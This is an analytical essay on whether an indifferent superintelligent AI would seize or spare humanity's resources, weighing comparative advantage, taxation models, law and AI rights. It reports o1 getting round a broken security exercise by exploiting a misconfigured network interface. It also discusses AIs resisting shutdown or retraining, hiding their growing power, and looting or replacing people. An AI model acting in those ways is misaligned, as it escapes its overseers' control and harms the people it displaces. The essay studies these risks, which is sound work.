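Writers who expect AIs to have open-ended goals often say that "most" goals call for more resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this precise by drawing an agent's final goals at random, to represent our ignorance of them. It counts an instrumental goal as convergent if such an agent is likely to make the choices that serve it. But companies select and train their AIs, so a result about random agents applies to those AIs only to the extent that training leaves their goals unknown. MIRI thinks that it largely does, because training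 tends to instil unpredictable proxies for whatever the trainers rewarded.

Yudkowsky also gives a commercial reason. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. So even if most AIs were easily satisfied, a single ambitious one could take the sunlight, unless the others stopped it.

He also argues that companies train AIs to persist when they train them to solve hard problems. In 2024 OpenAI tested its model o1 on a security exercise in which it had to break into a piece of software and read a hidden text, the "flag". When the software failed to start, o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the software that printed the flag. This is good evidence of persistence, but an AI can be persistent without being insatiable. Once o1 had the flag,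 it had nothing left to do in the exercise. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish, another of Yudkowsky's examples, plays persistently to win but doesn't seek anything outside the game.

Another argument is that training would probably give an AI many goals, and one open-ended goal would be enough to make it want all the sunlight, provided no other goal counted against taking it. Suppose the AI had 100 goals, each with a 99 per cent chance of being limited. If those chances were independent, the probability that all the goals were limited would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Independence is doubtful, though, because a training method that limited one goal might limit them all. An AI with 100 assorted goals might also well have one that concerned people, in which case it would not be indifferent to them.

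*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an AI with one rigid goal that determined all its decisions could not have an intelligence flexible enough for a complicated world. Even if this is true, it only rules out the paperclip maker. Humans have many shifting goals, and together they have still spread over most of the land on Earth.

Giving an AI a goal that it can meet with a "good enough" result does not guarantee restraint. Yudkowsky argues that such an AI might build a second one that was not so easily satisfied, just as a very lazy person might create tireless servants. But the first AI would have to trust the second to share its goal, and people have the same problem trusting the first. An AI that was easy to satisfy might not take that risk.

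### Rivals and waste heat

An AI with modest goals may still need a lot of resources if it has rivals. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. Moving a few days faster gains AIs as a group almost nothing, but it can decide which of them wins. An AI that held back to protect farmland might lose the war and then be unable to protect anything.

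Christiano also thought pollution from rapid industrial growth was a more plausible and more important danger than the Dyson sphere. Factories on Earth would come long before a shell around the Sun. MIRI writes that an AI building self-replicating machinery could make the planet uninhabitable within a few months.

The danger from waste heat depends heavily on how fast an AI economy would grow. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so adding a tenth to the heat it absorbs from the Sun would warm it by roughly 6°C, before any feedbacks. Machines would add that much if they used around 600 times the power humanity uses now and drew it from nuclear fuel or from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the Earth. Power use would have to double nine or ten times to reach that level, which would take less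 than a year if it doubled every month and nearly two centuries if it doubled every 20 years.

An AI could avoid the damage by moving its heavy industry into space or by growing more slowly at first. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay it by about a month. An AI with limited goals and no rivals would have little reason to object to the delay. For an AI that always wanted more, a month would be like Arnault's $77, a small loss that it had no reason to accept.

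### Can people be both negligible and a threat?

Soares's second reason for expecting the worst is that people might build a rival superintelligence. He thinks an AI would find it easier to destroy humanity than to monitor everyone forever, especially as people would try to evade monitoring. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) makes a similar comparison between executing a criminal and jailing him, which takes more resources.

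An indifferent AI that only wanted resources might overlook people on a remote island for as long as the island stayed habitable, but an AI that was hostile because it feared a rival would have a reason to look for them.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion under Soares's post, answered that guarding people would take few resources. Several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. Killing people might take even fewer resources, and a strictly indifferent AI would choose whichever option took the fewest. But if Shulman is right, even a slight reason to keep people alive could outweigh the danger they pose.

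The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that human weakness "cuts both ways". AIs acting together could easily kill us, but they would have almost no reason to, since we would be no threat to them. He compared this to Jeff Bezos, who has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his position. In Barnett's view, AIs could become vastly richer than people by selling their own labour, without the risks of trying to seize the world. He allowed for an exception if one AI became much more powerful than all people and other AIs combined.

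Barnett's argument works well against the fear of a rival AI, but less well against competition for resources. If the worker's house stood where Bezos wanted a warehouse, and no law protected it, the worker's weakness would make the house easier to take. One critic replied that AIs would get more from mining cities for raw materials than from human labour. Barnett responded that AIs would want secure property rights for themselves, so his case depends on law and on the presence of other AIs.

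Soares treats the danger from a rival AI as an extra reason, which makes human extinction "overdetermined". People can be both weak and dangerous, like a child with matches. But they could build a rival only while they still had advanced chips and the freedom to use them. An AI that controlled the chip factories and data centres would have removed most of the threat without killing anyone. The AI would therefore have most reason to fear a rival early on, when attacking people might still be risky. The danger to people from shells and waste heat comes later, when they can no longer resist. Counting both dangers in full at the same time overstates the case.

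The optimists have a similar difficulty. The essay's hope that an AI would avoid a fight depends on people being able to inflict serious losses on it, whereas Barnett's reassurance depends on people being harmless.

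## The view that trade pays however large the gap in ability

An AI might still want to hire people even if they could not harm or hinder it. Economists have known for two centuries that a party can gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything. Some writers conclude that people will always have something to sell to AIs, however capable the AIs become.

### Worse at everything, but still worth trading with

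A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make the good with fewer resources than the other party. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than the other party does. The economist David Ricardo explained the difference in 1817 with the example of England and Portugal. In the figures given by *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, England needed 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine and Portugal needed only 170, but both countries still gained by specialising.

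Yudkowsky doesn't think the principle will protect anyone from a superintelligence, but he gives a clear example of it. Two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours worked without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours worked with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both buns and hotdogs. But it gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so Sylvania has the comparative advantage in hotdogs. Suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Each country ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hotdogs it wanted, and trading has saved Freedonia an hour and Sylvania five. Any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog would leave both better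 off. They would gain nothing from trade only if those two ratios were the same.

This is true however large the gap is. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both jobs, making a hotdog would still take it as long as making 2.25 buns, and the same swap would still save it time, but only 3.6 seconds instead of an hour.

### Smith's argument from limited computing power

The economist Noah Smith (2024) applied the principle to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay that started a long argument online. He accepted that AI might become better than people at every task, but argued that most people could still have well-paid jobs. He compared AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because his time is limited and typing would leave him less of it for deals.

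AI is similarly limited by compute, the processing power it runs on, which is finite at any time and which human brains don't use. In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. Swapping them would be better only if the human could do more than $1,200 worth of engineering in the hour. Otherwise the human sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it.

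Readers told Smith that he had failed to imagine how cheap compute would get. He answered that no amount of compute would make the principle irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer and a richer society spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses, so putting AI on its least valuable tasks remains wasteful. He thought people's earnings might even keep rising, since the rich would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

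Others have since made similar arguments. Econlib, an economics website, uses the example of radiologists. AI now reads chest X-rays better than they do, but a radiologist also talks to the patient, works with other doctors and judges whether an abnormality needs treatment. This argument is weaker than Smith's because it assumes that AI does not do every part of the job well. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about a 2025 paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin describe the more general hope that even if people are like ants to an AI, its time will always have other uses, which leaves room for some exchange with people.

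*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* replies to the writer David Oks's restatement of this view. It argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a handful of leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. The principle of comparative advantage implies that some human work will have some value, but it does not determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains.

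### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem shows only that Freedonia and Sylvania do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. It assumes that each country can refuse to trade and keep what it has, so it does not compare trade with what Freedonia might gain by conquering Sylvania.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* uses the example of a dictator of England who conquers Portugal. The dictator would still want each country to do the work in which it had a comparative advantage, but whether the Portuguese were better or worse off would depend on his preferences. The principle is about who should do which job, so it applies to slavery as well as to trade.

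*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows how much more an AI might get by taking than by trading. Suppose you need 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If you make a video and swap it for two hamburgers, you save 10,000 joules, because making the hamburgers yourself would take 20,000. The AI saves 10 joules, because it makes two hamburgers instead of a video. But if it robbed you of the 10,000 joules you would use for your video, it would gain 1,000 times as much as it saves by trading, enough to make 500 videos. If it lost only the trade when a robbery failed, robbery would be worth trying with any chance of success above one in a thousand.

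Countries usually trade with neighbours they could invade, but this is weak evidence about AI. Hardly any country is better than another at everything. War also damages the other country's people and infrastructure, which are most of what an invader would want, and the invader's own citizens may object.

The gain from a trade must also exceed the time and trouble of dealing with the other party. When Freedonia was a thousand times faster, the swap saved it 3.6 seconds, and agreeing on the price might take longer than that. Someone also has to explain the job, wait for the result and check it, and a worker whose mistakes do enough damage isn't worth employing even unpaid. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks that people fail to trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. A superintelligence could talk to us, so communication may be less of an obstacle than the comparison with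 ants suggests.

### The cost of keeping a person alive

The theorem also assumes that both parties survive whatever happens. Freedonia and Sylvania each have a fixed supply of workers, and the example leaves out other uses for the resources that keep those workers alive. Yudkowsky objects, "It's not always profitable to pay horses enough hay for them to live on."

Upkeep is the land, energy and goods that a party needs to stay alive and working. Suppose a person's labour adds 4 units to an AI's output, and the land and energy that keep the person alive would yield 10 units if the AI used them for machines. The AI has three options:

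- If it leaves the person alone, it gets 0.
- If it trades, it gets 4, minus whatever it pays.
- If it replaces the person with machines, it gets 10, minus the cost of obtaining the land and energy.

Trade beats leaving the person alone, as the theorem implies, but replacement beats trade by at least 6 if the AI can obtain the land and energy at no loss to itself. In the terms used earlier, V is 10 and T is at most 4, so an indifferent AI will replace the person whenever C is below 6.

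This can happen without theft. Suppose a person owns nothing and has to buy what he needs to live. Whoever runs the machines will bid up to 10 for the land and energy he needs, and nobody will pay him more than 4 for his work. He still has a comparative advantage and can have a job if he wants one, but he can't live on the wage.

As AI improves, machines that get more out of the same energy may raise the 10, while better tools and a richer economy might make the person's work worth more than 4. The argument depends on which number grows faster, and the theorem does not determine that. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could. That seems right for an AI that is far better than people at using energy and can build whatever machines it needs.

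Ricardo himself made the same calculation in a chapter on machinery that he added to a later edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In his example, a farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he would get a greater return by feeding horses with the food that now goes to fifty of them. He buys the horses, and unless the farm's income rises enough to employ the men as well, "the population would become redundant". The men might find work in manufacturing or as servants, but only if there was enough produce to feed them.

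Nassau Senior, another economist of the period, thought Ricardo was wrong to worry about machines in general. But in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Senior made an exception for machines that consume what labourers would otherwise have consumed, by which he meant horses and working cattle, his "animated machines". Data centres fit the same exception because they take up land and use energy that people could use.

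### Smith's exception for energy

Smith's argument depends on compute limiting AI without limiting people. He accepts that it fails if the limit is energy, which both need. If anyone could make more compute just by using more energy, he writes, it might make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He points out that markets have done similar things before. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Historians think growing cash crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

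He doubted that it would come to this, for two reasons. First, turning energy into compute is difficult and very expensive, and the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If there were no spare chips in the example above, the land and energy might yield only 2 units instead of 10, and the AI would do better to trade. Second, he expected governments to step in by limiting the resources AI could use or taxing its owners.

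When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he put the exception first. He wrote that the real economic danger was that AI would "gobble up all the land and energy", and he called for laws to limit data centres' use of both. By his account, then, comparative advantage protects people only if a shortage of chips or a law stops AI from using the land and energy they need to live.

A shortage of chips may not last, since an AI that could do every job could also build chip factories. Smith responds to the prospect of cheap compute by arguing that AI's best uses become more valuable as AI spreads. If so, the problem gets worse, because AI's owners can also afford to pay more for energy.

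### Wages tied to the price of compute

The economist Pascual Restrepo worked out what would happen to wages if compute kept growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, given enough compute. Some of this work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Examples might be producing energy and advancing science. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is supplementary, because the economy can keep growing without any more of it. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

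Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of compute. A worker whose job would take c units of compute earns A × c. If an hour of the job takes 3 units and each unit produces $5 worth of goods, the wage is $15 an hour, however rich everyone else becomes. Workers in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, since otherwise someone would automate the jobs.

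Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H). If H stays at 100 while Q grows from 100 to 9,900, the share falls from half to one per cent, even though no one's wage changes. Restrepo expects the share to approach zero, because compute could grow to an estimated 10⁵⁴ operations per second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸.

In this model AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, or at least part of each kind. Restrepo explains that this does not contradict Ricardo, whose example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their prices. If AI specialised completely, its output would keep growing while the output of the jobs left to humans stayed fixed, and that shortage would hold the economy back.

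The result supports Smith's view that wages don't fall to zero, because a worker saves compute that has other uses. But it doesn't support the view that pay would rise generally towards $300 haircuts, because wages stop rising with the economy. Nobody would pay a human barber much more than an equally good robot costs, unless they specifically wanted a human.

Restrepo also finds that total wages would be higher than before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they did before, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least that much as a group. He points out that this holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI also needs land and energy, and would have to compete with AI for them. He thinks AI would help by expanding the supply of both. He argues that even if it did not, wages and rents combined would still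 rise, and people own the land as well as their labour.

Matthew Barnett argued that AIs would have little reason to attack people, but he warned in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that wages might not cover the bare cost of living.

### Horses and tractors

Wages and employment have risen through two centuries of automation. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. But horses once had a similar record. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the United States had six times as many horses and mules in 1900 as in 1840, although railways had replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph had replaced the Pony Express. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief used the comparison to predict that human labour would decline as horse labour had.

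American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, near the all-time peak. The number fell to 14.5 million by 1940 and to less than 3.4 million by 1958, 87 per cent below the 1920 level, according to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), written for the Department of Agriculture. From 1920 to 1954, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

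Csorba's figures show that horses kept a comparative advantage in some farm work. In 1956 farmers still used them for light jobs such as planting and cultivating, especially on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South that couldn't afford a tractor. But two-thirds of the farms that worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year, and they had to feed the animals all year. Slaughterhouses turned about 185,000 horses and mules into animal food that year, mostly for dogs and cats, equal to nearly half the year's decline in the number of horses and mules on farms.

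According to Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015), the decline happened because the marginal horse "was not worth its feed and care". Smith thinks feed was the smaller part of the cost, since food was getting cheaper, and that the larger part was land for city stables and the human time spent looking after the animals.

Horses did find new work. People in the United States now keep them mostly for sport, recreation and therapy, though some horses still work on ranches or pull Amish buggies (American Horse Council Foundation, *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry*, 2024). Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* gives a total of 6.65 million horses in the country in 2023, roughly a quarter of the number of horses and mules in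 1920. Most of these uses exist because people enjoy horses, so an AI that took no pleasure in human company would have no such use for people.

### What people have that horses did not

The horses were owned, so they never traded with anyone and could not refuse a deal. Their fate therefore doesn't refute Ricardo, but it shows what can happen to workers who own nothing and depend on someone else to decide whether they are worth their upkeep.

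Brynjolfsson and McAfee answer Leontief by listing what people can do and horses can't. People can own capital and live on its returns if their wages fall. They can vote to tax the owners of machines or to share out the profits. Alaska, for example, pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil money, which was $1,884 in 2014. If all that fails, people can revolt. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, rely on capital ownership. They expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but to leave most people far better off because of their investments.

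In the upkeep example, a person with no property earns at most 4 and can't afford to live. But if he owns the land and energy that sustain him, he can live off them. He can also lease them to the AI for up to 10, if the rent buys him as good a living elsewhere. The more productive the machines are, the more rent he can charge.

Many people don't own enough for this. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, usually little more than 5 per cent of the wealth. These people would depend on their votes, and so on a government able and willing to tax the AIs or their owners.

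All three protections also fail if the AI is able and willing to override them. Revolt works only against an opponent that the rebels can hurt. A vote matters only if those who control the machines obey the result. Smith assumed that people would own the AIs, but warned that AIs might one day demand to own themselves. An indifferent AI would again pay no more for the land than it would have to spend to seize it, unless something else, such as law or its own need for secure property, made it respect the owner's title.

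## The view that self-interest and law would restrain a stronger AI

An AI that could seize everything people own might still hold back if it expected to get more from them over time by leaving them something. It would not have to care about anyone to do this. Some writers rely on law instead, which a strong AI might obey for protection from other AIs.

Thompson makes the fullest case that self-interest would restrain a stronger AI. He imagines one that is indifferent to people and wants to make as many paperclips as possible, for which it needs zinc that people own. He then weakens the people's position in four steps and works out what the AI would do at each.

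### Punishment and escape

To begin with, people have a government that can punish the AI by fining it, capping its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI gains more by stealing zinc than by buying it, but gains least if it steals and is punished. It will therefore buy the zinc if it expects people to carry out the punishment. They will do so only if letting the theft go would leave them worse off. If recovering a lorryload of zinc costs more than the zinc is worth, the AI can steal it safely. Thompson notes that societies tolerate some crime for the same reason.

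Thompson then supposes that the AI can withstand any punishment, but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. People can move part of their zinc production to one of those areas. An AI that takes everything will lose future output this way, so it may prefer to "skim", taking little enough that people stay. He calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by stealing less.

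People benefit from this market only if they can leave and have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the neighbour takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. But an AI strong enough to ignore every sanction could presumably also close its borders, as East Germany did in 1961 when it was losing skilled workers to the West. Even if the borders were open, people could not take fixed assets such as zinc mines with them.

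### The settled bandit

Next, Thompson considers a case with no exit, either because the AIs collude or because one is far stronger than the rest. He borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, whose *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compared roving bandits with a "stationary bandit". Where roving bandits compete to steal, people have little reason to invest or produce, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down and monopolizes theft can take a regular share as tax. He then gains from keeping order and providing public goods, because richer subjects pay more. Olson called this stake in the subjects' prosperity an encompassing interest.

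A dominant AI would be in the same position. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in one period, and s what it gets in each later period, when people who have been robbed produce little. Let T be what it gets each period if it taxes them instead. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a unit received next period is worth to the AI today. Taxing for ever is worth T / (1 − δ), and looting is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI taxes if

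δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what it gains immediately by looting, and the left side is what it loses later.

Suppose people produce 100 units of zinc each period. The AI can take all 100 now and get only 5 in each later period, or it can take 40 every period and leave people 60. If δ is the AI's discount factor, the value it places now on a unit received one period later, it takes 40 every period when 95δ is at least 60, which means δ is at least about 0.63.

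Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He therefore warns against a proposal to build AIs that care only about the short term. Its supporters hope that such AIs would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down, but in his model short-sightedness is what leads an AI to loot.

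An AI that expects to live a long time may still be impatient if it can invest what it takes, because it has to compare future taxes with what the loot would earn. If its factories double their output every year, a unit seized today becomes two units next year, so the yearly δ is at most 0.5. In this example, the AI would loot no matter how long it expected to live. If output grew by 5 per cent a year instead, δ would be about 0.95 and the AI would tax.

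It also matters how long the AI expects to stay in power. Olson pointed out that an autocrat who expects a short reign gains by confiscating any asset worth more now than the tax it would yield during the reign. An AI that expected a rival to displace it soon would have the same incentive.

*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson's bandit is too much like a profit-maximising business, and cites Stalin and Mao as settled bandits who did not act like one. The objection applies less to a paperclip maker, which has no ideology to impose, than to an AI that wants something from people besides their output, such as a guarantee that they will never build a competitor.

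Even a rational tax collector might be a terrible ruler. Thompson accepts that the AI could in effect be a slave-owner, providing people with food, healthcare and education as long as doing so increased production. He takes comfort that such an owner would have no reason to be gratuitously cruel. But it would also have no reason to feed anyone too old or ill to work, unless neglecting them made the others work less.

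### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, so it has no future taxes to protect. People protect themselves as the villagers did in Leeson's study of African caravans, by producing just enough zinc to live on. The AI can steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay now for zinc they will make later, which it can't steal because it doesn't exist yet.

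Suppose ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere is worth 30 to the AI, and a delivery of zinc is worth 50 after subtracting the price. The AI pays in advance if waiting for the zinc reduces the value of the delivery by no more than two-fifths. People deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI will take what little they have to recover the debt.

Thompson describes people as worse off here than under the AI that taxes them, but his payoffs imply that they are better off if the AI is patient enough to pay, because they then get the full gain from trade. They do better because he lets them refuse to produce here, whereas he gives taxed people no choices. If taxed people could also refuse to produce, they could presumably get better terms too.

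It is doubtful that they could refuse. An AI that can come back to collect a debt can also come back to collect tribute, and it can threaten beforehand to punish anyone who does not have it ready. Schelling would have called this coercion, and it requires no payment in advance. Paying also carries a risk for the AI. Thompson suggests that this case could arise when many AIs each have a weak claim to the zinc, but then another AI might get to the delivery first.

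He concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, can happen only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### Replacing people with machines

In Thompson's paper, the AI can trade with people, tax them, rob them or ignore them, but it can't replace them. Future zinc may not exist yet, but the land, ore and power stations needed to produce it do. The following extension, which is not in the paper, adds the option of replacing people to the numbers above.

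Suppose the AI seizes the 100 units and spends them all on machines. It puts the machines on the people's land and runs them on the energy that kept the people alive. It gets nothing in the first period and 60 units in every later one, which is worth 60δ / (1 − δ) in total.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of looting | Value of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 105 | 60 |
| 0.65 | 114 | 109 | 111 |
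| 0.9 | 400 | 145 | 540 |

An impatient AI still loots. But replacing people yields more than taxing them whenever 60δ is more than 40, so the AI taxes people only if δ is between about 0.63 and 0.67. Above that range, the AI's patience harms people, because it will replace them, accepting one period without income to get 20 more units in every later period.

The machines in this example make only 60 units of zinc, while people made 100. The AI still prefers the machines because it had to leave 60 of the 100 units with people to keep them producing, so it got only 40. A ruler who lives on taxes may therefore replace its subjects with machines that use land and energy less productively, unlike in the earlier upkeep example, where machines replaced people by making better use of the same land and energy.

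Expensive machines can protect people for a time. If the machines cost 300 units instead of 100, replacement would be worth only 340 to an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, and it would keep taxing people until machines became cheaper. A more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.99, would pay the higher price at once.

Thompson argues that an AI would want human output because of comparative advantage, since its computing power might be better spent on interstellar engineering than on zinc. In the extension, this would reduce the machines' net yield, and replacement would never be worthwhile if the yield fell to 40 or below. But that depends on computing power being scarcer than land and energy, an assumption that was also the weak point of the argument from trade.

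The chance to leave would not help the inhabitants much either. An AI that wants the land for machines loses nothing when they go, and its neighbours may want their own land for the same purpose. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands were settled bandits in Olson's sense, with estates to pass on to their heirs, yet in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries many of them evicted their tenants because sheep farmers would pay more rent.

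Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, but doesn't explain what they would offer. They can't bribe an AI that wants nothing they have, and if it does want something, it could take it without stopping the harm.

### Hanson's case for law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether future robots will have the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares the problem to choosing a country to live in. You would want one that kept theft and violence in check, and you wouldn't much care how its inhabitants answered a survey of values. Until robots are vastly more capable than people, he wants them to be able and law-abiding, so that they make good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, he expects people to be like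 pensioners choosing where to retire, with few skills to sell but able to live comfortably on what they own if the robots respect their property.

Hanson argues that whether self-interest and law would restrain stronger robots depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as they use with people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he grants that people have some reason to fear robots. He recommends that people and robots live mixed together under shared institutions, so that many alliances include both.

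*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests why powerful robots might obey a law that protects weak people. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and its members may later become victims themselves. Law amounts to a promise by everyone to side with the victim. Anyone who wants to rob a weak group then has to persuade the holders of most of the power to switch sides together. That is hard to arrange in secret, because people who hear of the plan and keep quiet also risk punishment.

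If ten equally strong AIs lived alongside humans who had no power, six of the AIs could overrule the other four and rob the humans. But this would show that any six can rob anyone, and each of the six might be outvoted next time. That risk would give them a reason to refrain, so the humans' weakness would not matter as long as power was spread over enough AIs. An AI stronger than all the others combined would not have this reason, since it would not need to persuade anyone.

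The essay also warns that an obvious dividing line between people and AIs would be dangerous. If every AI expects that robbing people will not lead to AIs robbing one another, none has reason to fear the precedent. The essay therefore advises against separate laws for people and AIs, and expresses hope for a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures that would blur the line.

AIs might well need laws among themselves, but those laws could treat people as mere property. History suggests that this danger is serious. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South carefully protected property rights, including the right to own enslaved people. Today's law lets people own animals and kill them for food, and this has not made people's other property less secure.

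The comparison with pensioners has a similar weakness. Most voters expect to grow old, so they have a selfish reason to protect the old, much like the insurance motive in Vanderschraaf's model. An AI lacks this reason because it does not expect to become an elderly human.

### Giving AIs legal rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the law before AIs become that strong. At present an AI is its owner's property. An owner will want to switch off or retrain an AI that has the wrong goals, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if they both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

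A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and courts could enforce a deal of that size. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful surprise attack.

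In this sum, a distant deal is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If δ is the discount factor from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals worth 3 each has a present value of 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the series is worth 3,000. Frequent trade makes the condition much easier to meet, since at 1,000 deals a year a factor of 0.9994 per deal equals about 0.55 per year. The proposal therefore depends on how much the AI gains from trade each year compared with what it could seize.

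Even when trade is worth more than attack, a side that expects to be attacked should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein hope people could build trust by granting AIs rights early, while people could still make them work without pay. Rights would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could fine an AI for buying weapons or for improving itself without human oversight.

Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities as evidence that trade promotes peace. It found less religious conflict today in cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging about human groups, but the groups in these studies could not have replaced each other with machines.

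Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. If the first AIs to be considered for rights are that strong, they write, granting or refusing rights makes no difference: "We are dead either way." They expect that only an extremely powerful AI would pose this threat, one that could win while losing almost nothing and had no use for human work. Like Noah Smith, they make an exception for a shortage of energy, but they suggest that a powerful AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors. An AI with an open-ended goal could find a use for that energy too.

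They also concede that a moderately strong AI might use its wealth to become overwhelmingly strong before attacking. By then, people would no longer have any chance against it.

### The commitment problem

This worry is an instance of the commitment problem: a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. As *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains, the political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that this problem is one of two main reasons rational states fight. The other is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) draws on later work by Robert Powell to suggest that peace between great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power.

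Salib and Goldstein give an example of why war is usually wasteful. In it, people and AIs are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. If there are 100 units to begin with, each side can expect 40 from fighting, so each prefers any peaceful split that gives it more than 40.

A shift in power can prevent a peaceful split. Suppose the 100 units arrive every year for ten years, a war would permanently reduce them to 80, and the winner would keep everything. After the first year, the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent. It can then expect 72 units a year from war, so it will not accept less, which leaves people with at most 28. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units in the first year, they would get no more than 100 + 9 × 28 = 352 over the ten years, whereas they can expect 400 if they fight in the first year. So they fight, although an even split would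 have given each side 500. The AI would promise an even split, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies this theory to AIs with broadly human abilities and argues that both of Fearon's causes are especially likely to arise between them and people. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot easily tell what is happening inside an AI, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. The causes can also make each other worse, because an AI that expects people to attack a rising power has a reason to hide its rise.

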